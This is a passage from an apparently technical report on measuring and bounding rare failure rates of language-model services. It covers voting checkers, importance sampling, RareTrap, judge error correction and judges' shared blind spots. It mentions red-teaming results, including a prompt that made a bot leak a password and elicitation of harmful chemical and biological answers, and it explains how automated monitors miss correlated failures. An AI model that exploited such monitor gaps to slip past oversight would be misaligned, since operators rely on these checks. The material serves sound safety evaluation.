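Judging an answer's content requires reading it together with the question. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, use several copies of a language model to do this. Each copy votes on a proposed output, and if fewer than *k* of *n* approve, the system generates a new one.

If each checker approves a bad output with probability *a*, independently of the others, the output passes with probability

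Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *a*^*i* · (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

The same formula applies to good outputs, with their own approval rate. If a share *b* of proposals is bad, and bad and good proposals pass with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the failure rate among accepted outputs is

*b* · *p*₁ / (*b* · *p*₁ + (1 − *b*) · *p*₂).

In one experiment, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o-mini answered incorrectly 62 times out of 100. Checkers approved 20.6% of the bad outputs and 72.9% of the good ones. With six checkers, the failure rate fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked output. In another experiment, a prompt made a customer-service bot reveal a password 22% of the time without checkers and 3.2% of the time with them. Watts and Sokol write that an output needed four approvals, but their formula gives their predicted failure rates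 only if it needed three.

They also estimate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked output in the maths task, and 160 times as much in the password task. They extrapolated these figures from 100 and 50 sampled outputs respectively, using only one prompt per task. A sample of 100 can easily miss a type of error that occurs in 1% of outputs, and such an error could determine the result if the checkers often fail to catch it.

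The checkers may all miss the same errors, just as the separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Watts and Sokol prove that enough voting can make failures arbitrarily rare if some good output has a higher approval rate than every bad one. Otherwise, stricter voting can raise the error rate among accepted outputs. Suppose 1% of outputs contain a plausible error, and each checker approves those outputs 95% of the time but good outputs only 73% of the time. If the system requires 20 unanimous approvals, about two thirds of the outputs it accepts will contain the error.

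### Properties that code enforces

Ordinary code can guarantee some properties without calibration cases or votes. For example, it can deny the billing assistant permission to change accounts. It can also enforce a required format, such as a form with a date and an amount, by rejecting every reply that doesn't fit. These properties hold for every input if the code is correct and the model has no way around it.

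A correct format doesn't show that the content is right. Kotte describes models that extract the wrong medication from a clinical note or the wrong account number from a financial filing. The output can still fit the format, so the error goes unnoticed. In Kotte's test of filling in structured fields, the error averaged 3.3%, by far the lowest of the eight datasets but still too high for many uses.

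An operator can sometimes reduce what the model has to get right. For example, ordinary code can copy the amount due from the customer's account record, so the model never writes that number and only has to explain why the charge is on the bill.

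## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Once abstention, filters and ordinary code have removed the common failures, the rest may be too rare to measure by running the service and counting. The number of failures in a sample typically varies by roughly its square root, so estimating the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that this requires 10 million trials if the rate is 1 in 100,000. The same precision requires 100 billion trials if the rate is 1 in a billion.

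Putting an upper bound on a failure rate takes fewer trials than estimating the rate itself. About 300,000 trials without a failure show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. But that result doesn't distinguish a rate of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, and for an operator with a billion conversations a year, those rates mean 1,000 expected failures and one, respectively.

### Drawing failures more often

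Importance sampling needs far fewer test cases than direct sampling. The tester draws cases from a distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each failure to correct for the change in distribution.

As before, the failure rate *p* is the sum over all inputs of *P(x)* · *q(x)*, the share of use times the chance of failure. Let *S(x)* be the probability that the tester's sampler draws *x*. Multiplying and dividing each term by *S(x)* leaves the sum unchanged:

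*p* = Σ *S(x)* · [*P(x)*/*S(x)*] · *q(x)*.

The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from *S*, so the tester can estimate it from *n* trials:

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ · *f*ᵢ.

Here *f*ᵢ is 1 if trial *i* fails and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the weight *P(x)*/*S(x)* of the case in that trial. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated tests equals *p*, as long as the sampler can draw every case that can fail.

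Suppose the billing assistant fails only in disputes about foreign-currency refunds. These make up 1 in 10,000 conversations and the assistant gets 10% of them wrong, so the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester builds a sampler that draws these disputes half the time and gives each one a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 2,000 trials, about 1,000 are such disputes and the assistant fails in about 100 of them. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, or 1 in 100,000, with the same 10% standard error that ordinary sampling reaches after 10 million trials.

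The ideal sampler would draw only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal *p*, so a single trial would give the exact answer. Nobody can build that sampler without already knowing *p*, so testers approximate it.

### How a stable estimate can be far too low

Now suppose the assistant also gets 10% of disputes about joint accounts wrong, and that these make up 1 in 2,000 conversations. The true failure rate is 6 in 100,000. The tester doesn't know about this weakness, and the sampler happens to draw joint accounts in only 1 trial in 100,000.

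In 99.8% of tests, the 2,000 trials include no joint-account failure. The estimate is then near 1 in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate, and repeating the test gives much the same answer. In the other 0.2%, one joint-account failure with a weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 2.5%, roughly 400 times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased because its average over all tests equals the true rate, but almost every tester will report a figure that is far too low.

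Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(*p̂*) = (*p*²/*n*) · [(1 − *r*)/*r* + χ²/*r*],

where *r* is the share of the sampler's trials that fail, and χ² measures how far the sampler's mix of failures departs from the natural mix. In the example, *r* is about 5%. Joint accounts cause five-sixths of natural failures but only 1 in 50,000 of the sampler's, which makes χ² nearly 35,000. The true standard error is about 19 times the failure rate. A tester who has seen only foreign-currency failures would calculate 10%.

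The usual diagnostics don't reveal neglected failures, because they use the same sample as the estimate. One common check is whether a few large weights dominate the result, but here every observed failure has the same weight. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, most batches contained none of the neglected failures, so the estimates of χ² were far too low.

Drawing some of the cases from ordinary use partly remedies this. If these cases make up 10% of the sample, no weight can exceed 10, which limits the wild overestimates. But adding them does little to find the missing failures. In the billing example, about 99% of tests would still include no joint-account failure.

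### Rare failures among many inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, first posed this problem for language models. They gave random strings, such as hexadecimal digits or Spanish words, to very small models with one, two or four layers. A string counted as a "failure" if it made a chosen token the model's most probable next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings to get reference rates, and picked tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could then use 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find a failure in most cases.

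Two importance samplers, which favoured strings that raised the chosen token's score, gave the best estimates, ahead of methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activity and extend it into the tail. One of the distribution-fitting methods, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, treating the two parts as independent, so *n* states yield *n*² synthetic ones.

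Importance sampling still has to find at least one input that fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. They therefore remain interested in methods that study a model's internal activity.

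Because their samplers often returned estimates of zero, the researchers fitted a curve to the known rates and used it to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester in practice has no known rates to fit a curve to.

Kim and colleagues studied more recognisable failures: wrong answers to school maths problems. They used nine problem templates, each with blanks for names and numbers that can be filled in about 100,000 ways. The system under test answers each problem several times and takes the majority answer. Errors clustered strongly in all three models tested, which are small and now old. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 86% of the failures on one template occurred when a ratio of sugar to water contained a 1, because the model wrongly converted cups to teaspoons. A single value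 accounted for 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on another template and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's on a third.

The researchers found these clusters automatically with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw problems with every value equally likely, and record which ones fail.
2. For each blank, calculate how often each value appears among the failures, using the importance weights.
3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies.
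4. Repeat for ten rounds, mix in some ordinary draws, and use the resulting sampler to estimate the failure rate.

The method is named after the quantity it minimises, which measures the mismatch between the sampler and the ideal one. It treats the blanks as independent, so it fits a failure caused by one number better than one that needs a particular combination. It also can't start improving the sampler until a sample produces a failure.

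The method's largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini with 16 votes per problem. With four votes on the same template, the factor was about 1.1 because random slips hid the systematic error. The factor was no more than about 17 for any other combination of model and template, and less than 3 for many. The method saved almost nothing on a template that Gemini got wrong 2.6% of the time.

These savings are also somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues used approximate 99% intervals and reported only the settings in which 98% to 100% of repeated intervals contained the reference rate. A tester who doesn't know that rate can't make the same selection.

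On one template, the estimated failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen, a difference that a benchmark of a few hundred questions would miss. Neither rate is close to the 0.001% in the paper's title. The results that reach that level are exact bounds of 5.3 failures per million, for combinations in which a million draws produced no failure. Those draws reused between 16 and 40 stored answers per problem, so the bounds depend on fresh answers behaving like the stored ones.

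### Rare replies to one prompt

A model can also fail only rarely on a given prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. For each request, they sampled one reply at temperature 0, then 10,000 with ordinary randomness.

| Model | Prompts with a harmful reply, one attempt | Prompts with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
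|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A prompt appears in the right-hand column whether one in 10,000 of its replies is harmful or half of them are. The column is also sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would put 63% of perfectly safe prompts there.

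To estimate the rate for each prompt, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampler. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model's probability is 10% higher at every token, a 200-token reply has a weight of about 190 million. To keep the sampler close to the original, they mixed the two models, using the cross-entropy method to choose the mixture and the strength of the alteration.

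Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The comparison can't test estimates of much lower rates, because the reference figures come from only 10,000 replies. Even ten harmful replies in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the researchers left out prompts that produced no harmful replies. Some of their published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which the experiment could not check.

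That very low figure is for one request to Phi-4. When another model reworded the request in 25 harmless ways, the highest estimate among the new versions was 0.15%, about 300 million times the original estimate. An accurate rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the rates for other wordings.

Yang and colleagues tested rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could verify. In most of their tests, the event was that a particular token appears somewhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns the token a probability, and adding up these probabilities until the token first appears or the text ends gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. Every run contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears, so the researchers could establish rates near 1 in a billion to within about 1%. They then gave the estimation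 methods only the yes-or-no results of whether the token appeared.

The method trains the altered copy to produce the event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value. Ordinary sampling would need about 92 million. Including training, the method used about 950 times less computing than ordinary sampling would.

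For more common events, the training takes more computing than it saves. Estimating the probability of one event, which was 0.26%, took one-twelfth as many samples as ordinary sampling but about 59 times as much computing. Errors were also larger on Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters and is still small by current standards.

The training also needs a signal that shows whether the copy is getting closer to producing the event. These tests used the probability of the chosen token, which is a nearly ideal signal. For an event such as an agent deleting important data, Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. A signal that also rewards harmless deletions only wastes some samples. But if the signal leaves out one way of losing data, the trained copy will probably rarely produce it, and the estimate will be too low for the same reason as in the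 joint-account example.

### Reaching rare failures in steps

A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the product of three probabilities of 1 in 10. Stepwise rare-event simulation uses this fact to replace one rare event with a series of common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method in a tool called RareTrap, which only needs to send prompts and read replies.

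In one test, the failure was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. RareTrap sent 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the replies exceeded 878 tokens. It kept the prompts behind those 100 replies and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brought the reply back under 878 tokens. This produced a new set of 1,000, all above the first threshold. The longest tenth of these exceeded 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set exceeded 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

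0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%.

This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of ordinary trials would have found about one such reply, too few for a useful estimate.

The method needs a score that rises as a failure gets closer. Reply length works well, but there may be no such score for a wrong answer about a late fee. RareTrap also builds each new set of prompts from those it kept from the previous set. If some prompts lead to extremely long replies but their near neighbours lead to short ones, the search may discard that whole region at the first step.

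A RareTrap probability also depends on where the prompts come from. The tool draws random points and uses a second model's vocabulary to convert them into 40-token strings. With one prompt source, the estimated chance of a 20,000-token reply ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models. Changing the source lowered the estimate for Nemotron Nano 9B from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues warn that these are controlled reference measures and don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. People rarely send random strings, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

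RareTrap was compared with ordinary sampling in four settings, and its average estimate fell within the 95% interval each time. Its claimed accuracy is limited to the range of probabilities that those comparisons cover. Ties, such as many replies of the same length, can bias the result.

Parulekar and Liu use the same stepwise idea to search over patterns of the model's internal activity instead of prompts. Their method seldom returns an estimate of zero as a result, but it draws those patterns from a fitted distribution, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. An operator who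 promises a maximum failure rate has good reason to prefer overestimates.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Another approach is to measure a small set of queries closely and predict what a much larger set will contain, without looking for the rarest failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query they calculate its elicitation probability, which is *q(x)* with the unwanted behaviour counted as the failure.

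They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *q*), and sort the queries by score. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the top end follows a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/*n* then gives −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a* as the forecast of the worst score among *n* queries.

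On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln *q* by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the top 1% starts at an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a forecast of 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries. Another division gives 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

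The researchers use the same line to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They also use it to forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query gets a single reply, which can be high even if no single query is likely to fail.

In the main test, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and gave them to four then-current Claude models. The forecast worst-query probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, or 86% in one summary figure for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

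The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts depend on only ten data points and come without confidence limits, so a user can't tell in advance which ones are accurate.

Most of these tests also used the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in for the real failure. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key term, the forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. In all the tests, the evaluated queries and the later ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, though they suggest that developers could draw the queries from past use.

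Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, and it predicted well the worst case among the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same requests, and forecasting for new requests would be harder.

### Which results are bounds

| Study | What varies | Rarest rates checked | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
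| Kim and colleagues | Numbers and names in a maths problem | About 1 in 10,000 | Unbiased estimate with an approximate interval; exact bound where nothing failed |
| Wu and Hilton | Random strings | 1 in a billion | Importance sampling: unbiased in principle. Fitted distributions: extrapolation |
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | About 1 in 10,000 | Unbiased estimate |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | 1 in a billion | Unbiased estimate |
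| Eshra and colleagues | Random strings | Rates that ordinary sampling can also measure | Approximately unbiased estimate |
| Parulekar and Liu | Internal activity | 1 in a billion | Estimate that depends on a fitted distribution |
| Jones and colleagues | Generated queries | Worst query among 90,000 | Extrapolation |

Dividing an unbiased estimate of the failure rate by 20 gives a 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate. The estimate is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the true rate. The bound holds even if the sampler misses some failures. No similar rule gives an upper bound, because an unbiased estimate can be too low almost every time.

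A bounded failure-rate claim needs an upper bound on the failure rate. For short replies to one prompt, the tester can get this bound by adding up exact probabilities. Otherwise, the tester must rule out failures that the sampler never draws. This takes as many failure-free ordinary trials as testing the service directly, unless the tester can show from how the service works that the sampler covers every way the service can fail.

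## Errors made in judging what counts as a failure

A tester who runs 3 million ordinary trials still has to decide which of them failed, and at that scale a language model usually does the judging. It misses some failures and flags some acceptable replies, so an upper bound on the rate of flagged replies is not an upper bound on the rate of real failures.

### From flags to failures

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable trials that it flags. If the true failure rate is *p*, the flagged rate is

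*r* = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*), so *p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose the billing assistant fails in 0.1% of conversations, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The judge then flags about 1.09% of conversations (0.09% correctly and 0.999% wrongly), so only about one in twelve flagged conversations is an actual failure.

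The formula recovers the true rate if the operator knows both error rates exactly, but a small error in *f* makes the corrected rate badly wrong. The corrected rate is 0.21% if the operator estimates *f* at 0.9%, and negative if the estimate is 1.1%. Measuring *f* to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 human labels, and using those labels to measure the failure rate directly would give a more precise result.

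Checking every flag takes people less work than reading every conversation. In 100,000 conversations, they would review about 1,089 flags and confirm 90 as failures, but they would not find the ten failures that the judge missed.

False flags are also common in practice. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines a judge that checks database queries written by a language model. The judge had wrongly flagged 148 of the 234 cases in a calibration set, or 63%. A false-positive rate would be higher if some of the 234 queries were unacceptable, because it would count only the acceptable ones in the denominator.

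### When the judge flags nothing

When a judge flags no conversations in a test, there are no false positives to remove, but the judge may have missed failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the judge flags a fraction *s* of real failures (its sensitivity), then the flagged rate *r* is at least *s* · *p*, so *p* is at most *r*/*s*. After 2,995 conversations without a flag, the binomial formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on *r*. If the judge's sensitivity is 80%, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 0.1%/0.8, or 0.125%.

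This calculation treats the judge's 80% sensitivity as exact. Suppose the operator estimated it from 50 known failures, of which the judge caught 40. The operator can divide the permitted 5% error equally between the flagged rate and the sensitivity. The upper bound on the flagged rate then rises to 0.123%, and the lower bound on sensitivity is 66%. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of 0.19% on the failure rate, almost twice the bound that ignores the judge's errors.

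At a failure rate of 0.1%, finding those 50 failures by random sampling would take about 50,000 human labels. An operator could instead plant errors or reuse failures from debug testing, but these may be easier to catch than failures in ordinary use because somebody has already thought of or noticed them.

### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee and colleagues derive an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Written in terms of failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

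[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *p*² · *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² · *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*s* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of machine-judged trials, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable trials that people have labelled. Machine verdicts are cheap, so the tester can make the first term very small. Only more human labels or a better judge can shrink the other two.

In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels, 95% intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On votes from Arena, the corrected intervals had 95% to 99% coverage but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is far too wide to test a limit of 1%.

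The operator could also estimate the failure rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when adding the judge helps. If the judge is equally accurate on failures and acceptable trials, and the failure rate is 1%, the judge must be at least 99.0% accurate to meet their condition. For rare failures, then, the judge's error rate has to be about as low as the failure rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

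In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. They convert the limit on real failures into a limit on flags, then lower the flag limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge. The table applies their formula to the billing service's 2.5% limit, with the same judge as before and an assumed 25 failures among the 1,000 human-labelled conversations.

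| Evidence | True failure rate at which the service has an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels | 1.7% |
| 1,000 human labels and 10,000 machine verdicts | 1.8% |
| 10,000 machine verdicts, with the judge's error rates known exactly | 2.2% |

The machine verdicts add little because the operator knows too little about the judge. Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the oracle gap. Their method relies on normal approximations, so it only approximately controls the risk of wrongly passing a service. They warn that it may lose accuracy when failures are rare, and their simulations used a limit of 25%.

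Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels suggest. Also grouping trials by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The method reduces variance by allowing some bias, so it is better suited to estimating the failure rate than to guaranteeing an upper limit on it.

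### Which trials people should audit

A random audit can correct the judge's failure rate without separate estimates of *s* and *f*. Suppose a judge flags 1.1% of 10,000 conversations. People check a random 1,000 of them and find three failures, where the judge had flagged 11. The judge's rate was 0.8 percentage points too high in the audit, so the corrected rate for the whole set is 0.3%. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, and it works with any judge because the audit measures the judge's net error.

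*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) extends the idea to audits that select informative cases more often and can stop at any time. Its experiments had a target of 500 to 1,500 human labels. Validity depends on the random choice of cases to audit, so a worse judge only increases the number of labels needed. The intervals remained valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases.

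When failures are rare, a machine judge does little to improve a simple random audit. With a failure rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the best weighting of the judge's verdicts reduces the number of human labels needed by about 7%. Auditing flagged and unflagged trials separately is more efficient, but an operator who reviews mostly flagged trials will learn little about the failures the judge missed. In this example, a large audit is most precise when 77% of its labels go to unflagged trials, because the tenth of failures that the judge misses are spread over 99% of all trials.

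Putting an upper bound on the failures a judge misses also takes many human labels. Suppose a judge screens 100,000 conversations and people confirm 90 of its flags as failures, then check 2,995 random unflagged conversations and find no failures. At 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of the unflagged conversations failed, so the overall failure rate is at most 0.19%. Without independent evidence of the judge's sensitivity, showing that at most 0.1% of unflagged conversations failed takes as many failure-free human checks as showing an overall rate of at most 0.1% without a judge.

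Auditors can sample unflagged trials that seem risky more heavily, such as those where the judge was unsure, as long as every trial has some chance of selection and they reweight the results. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a sample of 3,000 translated passages that overrepresented high-risk ones. The share with major errors was 6.9% in the sample but 2.9% after weighting to the full collection. The weighting corrected for how the passages were chosen, but not for mistakes by the panel of language models that labeled them.

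Human auditors make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if testers treat human labels as the truth, the measured sensitivity is the judge's agreement with the annotator. Suppose reviewers catch every real failure but also wrongly fail 0.5% of acceptable conversations. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, most of the "failures" in a random audit will be reviewers' mistakes. A judge that catches 90% of real failures would appear to catch about 16%. The tester can correct for this if they know the reviewers' error rates and those errors are independent of the judge's. A second expert review of every apparent failure would remove most of these mistakes.

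### Using the same correction for another model

Testers would need fewer human labels if they could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the failure rate changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. Fiedler (2026) tests what happens when those two rates differ between models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

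On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But when the correction used the same estimates of the judge's errors for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (*s* − *f* = 0.09) than for Qwen (*s* − *f* = 0.38). The correction divides by this difference, so a small mismatch between the shared estimates and a model's own error rates can produce a large error. Fiedler recommends publishing *s* − *f* for each model, with a confidence interval. An operator who updates the billing assistant should therefore measure the judge's errors again, even if the judge has not changed.

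Such differences arise partly because a judge can make the same mistakes as the tested model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared blind spot

Operators often add more judges and treat agreement as evidence that the verdicts are right, but this can miss errors the judges share. Suppose 100 of 10,000 billing conversations fail, 60 of them because the assistant misreads a refund rule. Two judges misread the rule as the assistant does, so they flag the other 40 failures and nothing else. They agree on all 10,000 conversations, and a third judge with the same misunderstanding would agree too. Each judge's sensitivity is 40%, and the flagged rate is 0.4%, while the true failure rate is 1%.

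*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often this kind of overlap occurs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two replies with 91% to 93% accuracy, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93% of the time. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company.

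Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. No vote among the nine could have corrected those 51 items.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared mistakes. Zhao likewise argues that statistical models of judges' errors need audited reference cases. These cases should include failures the service produced, because planted errors may not involve the beliefs the service and the judge share.

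*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge made errors in the same places. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading and conventions that the rubric (the written scoring rules) left unstated. The data could not separate these causes, but if a convention was left unstated, the error is partly due to how failure was defined.

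### When the rubric has two readings

The billing claim counts "materially wrong advice" as a severe failure. Suppose the assistant correctly explains a late fee but doesn't mention that the customer could have it waived. One reader may call this answer accurate but unhelpful, while another may call it materially wrong. If the failure rate is 1% under the first reading and 4% under the second, a judge that consistently applies the first will produce an interval that narrows around 1% as labels are added. More labels from that judge can't show which reading the operator meant.

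Anahtarci (2026) proves a general version of this in *NL-PAC*. Suppose two readings give different labels on a share *D* of inputs, and the available labels would look the same whichever reading was intended. Any yes-or-no rule learned from those labels is wrong under one reading or the other on each disputed input, so its error rates under the two readings add up to at least *D*. At least one of those rates is therefore *D*/2 or more, however many labels there are.

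Anahtarci applied the result to Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, which labelled comments as toxic or safe. The rubric didn't say whether sarcasm counted as toxic. For 29 of 100 comments, the model gave both labels a probability of at least 20%. After allowing for sampling error at 90% confidence, the worst-case error was at least 8.4%.

A reworded prompt gave a lower bound of zero because the model put nearly all its probability on one label. The new wording still didn't specify how to label sarcasm, so the judge's confidence isn't evidence that the rubric is clear. The 8.4% figure is also specific to this model and prompt. It doesn't measure how much people would disagree, because the two candidate readings Anahtarci wrote out didn't match the labels the model rated as possible.

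The operator has to rewrite an ambiguous rubric to settle its meaning, for example by stating whether omitting a possible waiver is a severe failure. If customers and the operator can't agree, the operator can publish a separate failure rate for each reading. A stricter option is to count a conversation as a failure if it fails under any listed reading. An upper bound on that rate is also an upper bound on the rate under each reading.

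## Test estimates compared with rates in real use

Even with a clear rubric and an accurate judge, an upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the requests and the system that the operator tested. It may not hold in real use if users ask for different things, the supplier changes the system, or the model behaves differently than it did in the test.

### When the mix of requests changes

Suppose the billing assistant fails on 0.1% of easy requests and 5% of hard ones. If 2% of requests are hard, the overall failure rate is

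0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%.

If the company then introduces a complicated tariff and the share of hard requests rises to 20%, the rate becomes

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%.

The assistant's failure rate on each kind of request is unchanged, but its overall failure rate is more than five times as high because the mix of requests has changed. A 0.3% bound calculated from the first mix would be false for the second, no matter how many conversations the operator had tested.

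There is a general limit on how much damage such a change can do. The total variation distance δ between two distributions is the share of traffic that would have to move to turn one into the other. Here 18% of requests moved from easy to hard, so δ is 0.18. If *P* is the tested profile, *P′* the new one, and the chance of failure *q(x)* on each input stays the same, then

*p′* − *p* = Σ [*P′(x)* − *P(x)*] · *q(x)*.

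Only inputs that became more common can raise this sum. Since *q(x)* is at most 1, the sum rises by at most the total probability those inputs gained, which is δ.

This limit is useless for very low failure rates. In the example, it allows a rise of 18 percentage points, but the actual rise was 0.88. To be sure that a service with a bound of 0.1% stays below 0.2%, the operator would have to show that δ is at most 0.001. A single new kind of request that makes up 0.1% of traffic and always fails would use up that whole allowance. Samples of free text can't show that δ is this small, because almost every message is new, so even two samples from the same population would have few messages in common.

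A limit based on ratios is tighter. If no input has become more than *c* times as common, the new failure rate is at most *c* times the old one. In the example, hard requests became ten times as common, so the new rate can't exceed 2% if the mix among hard requests stayed the same. But the ratio is infinite for requests that never occurred before, which are often the ones an operator worries about.

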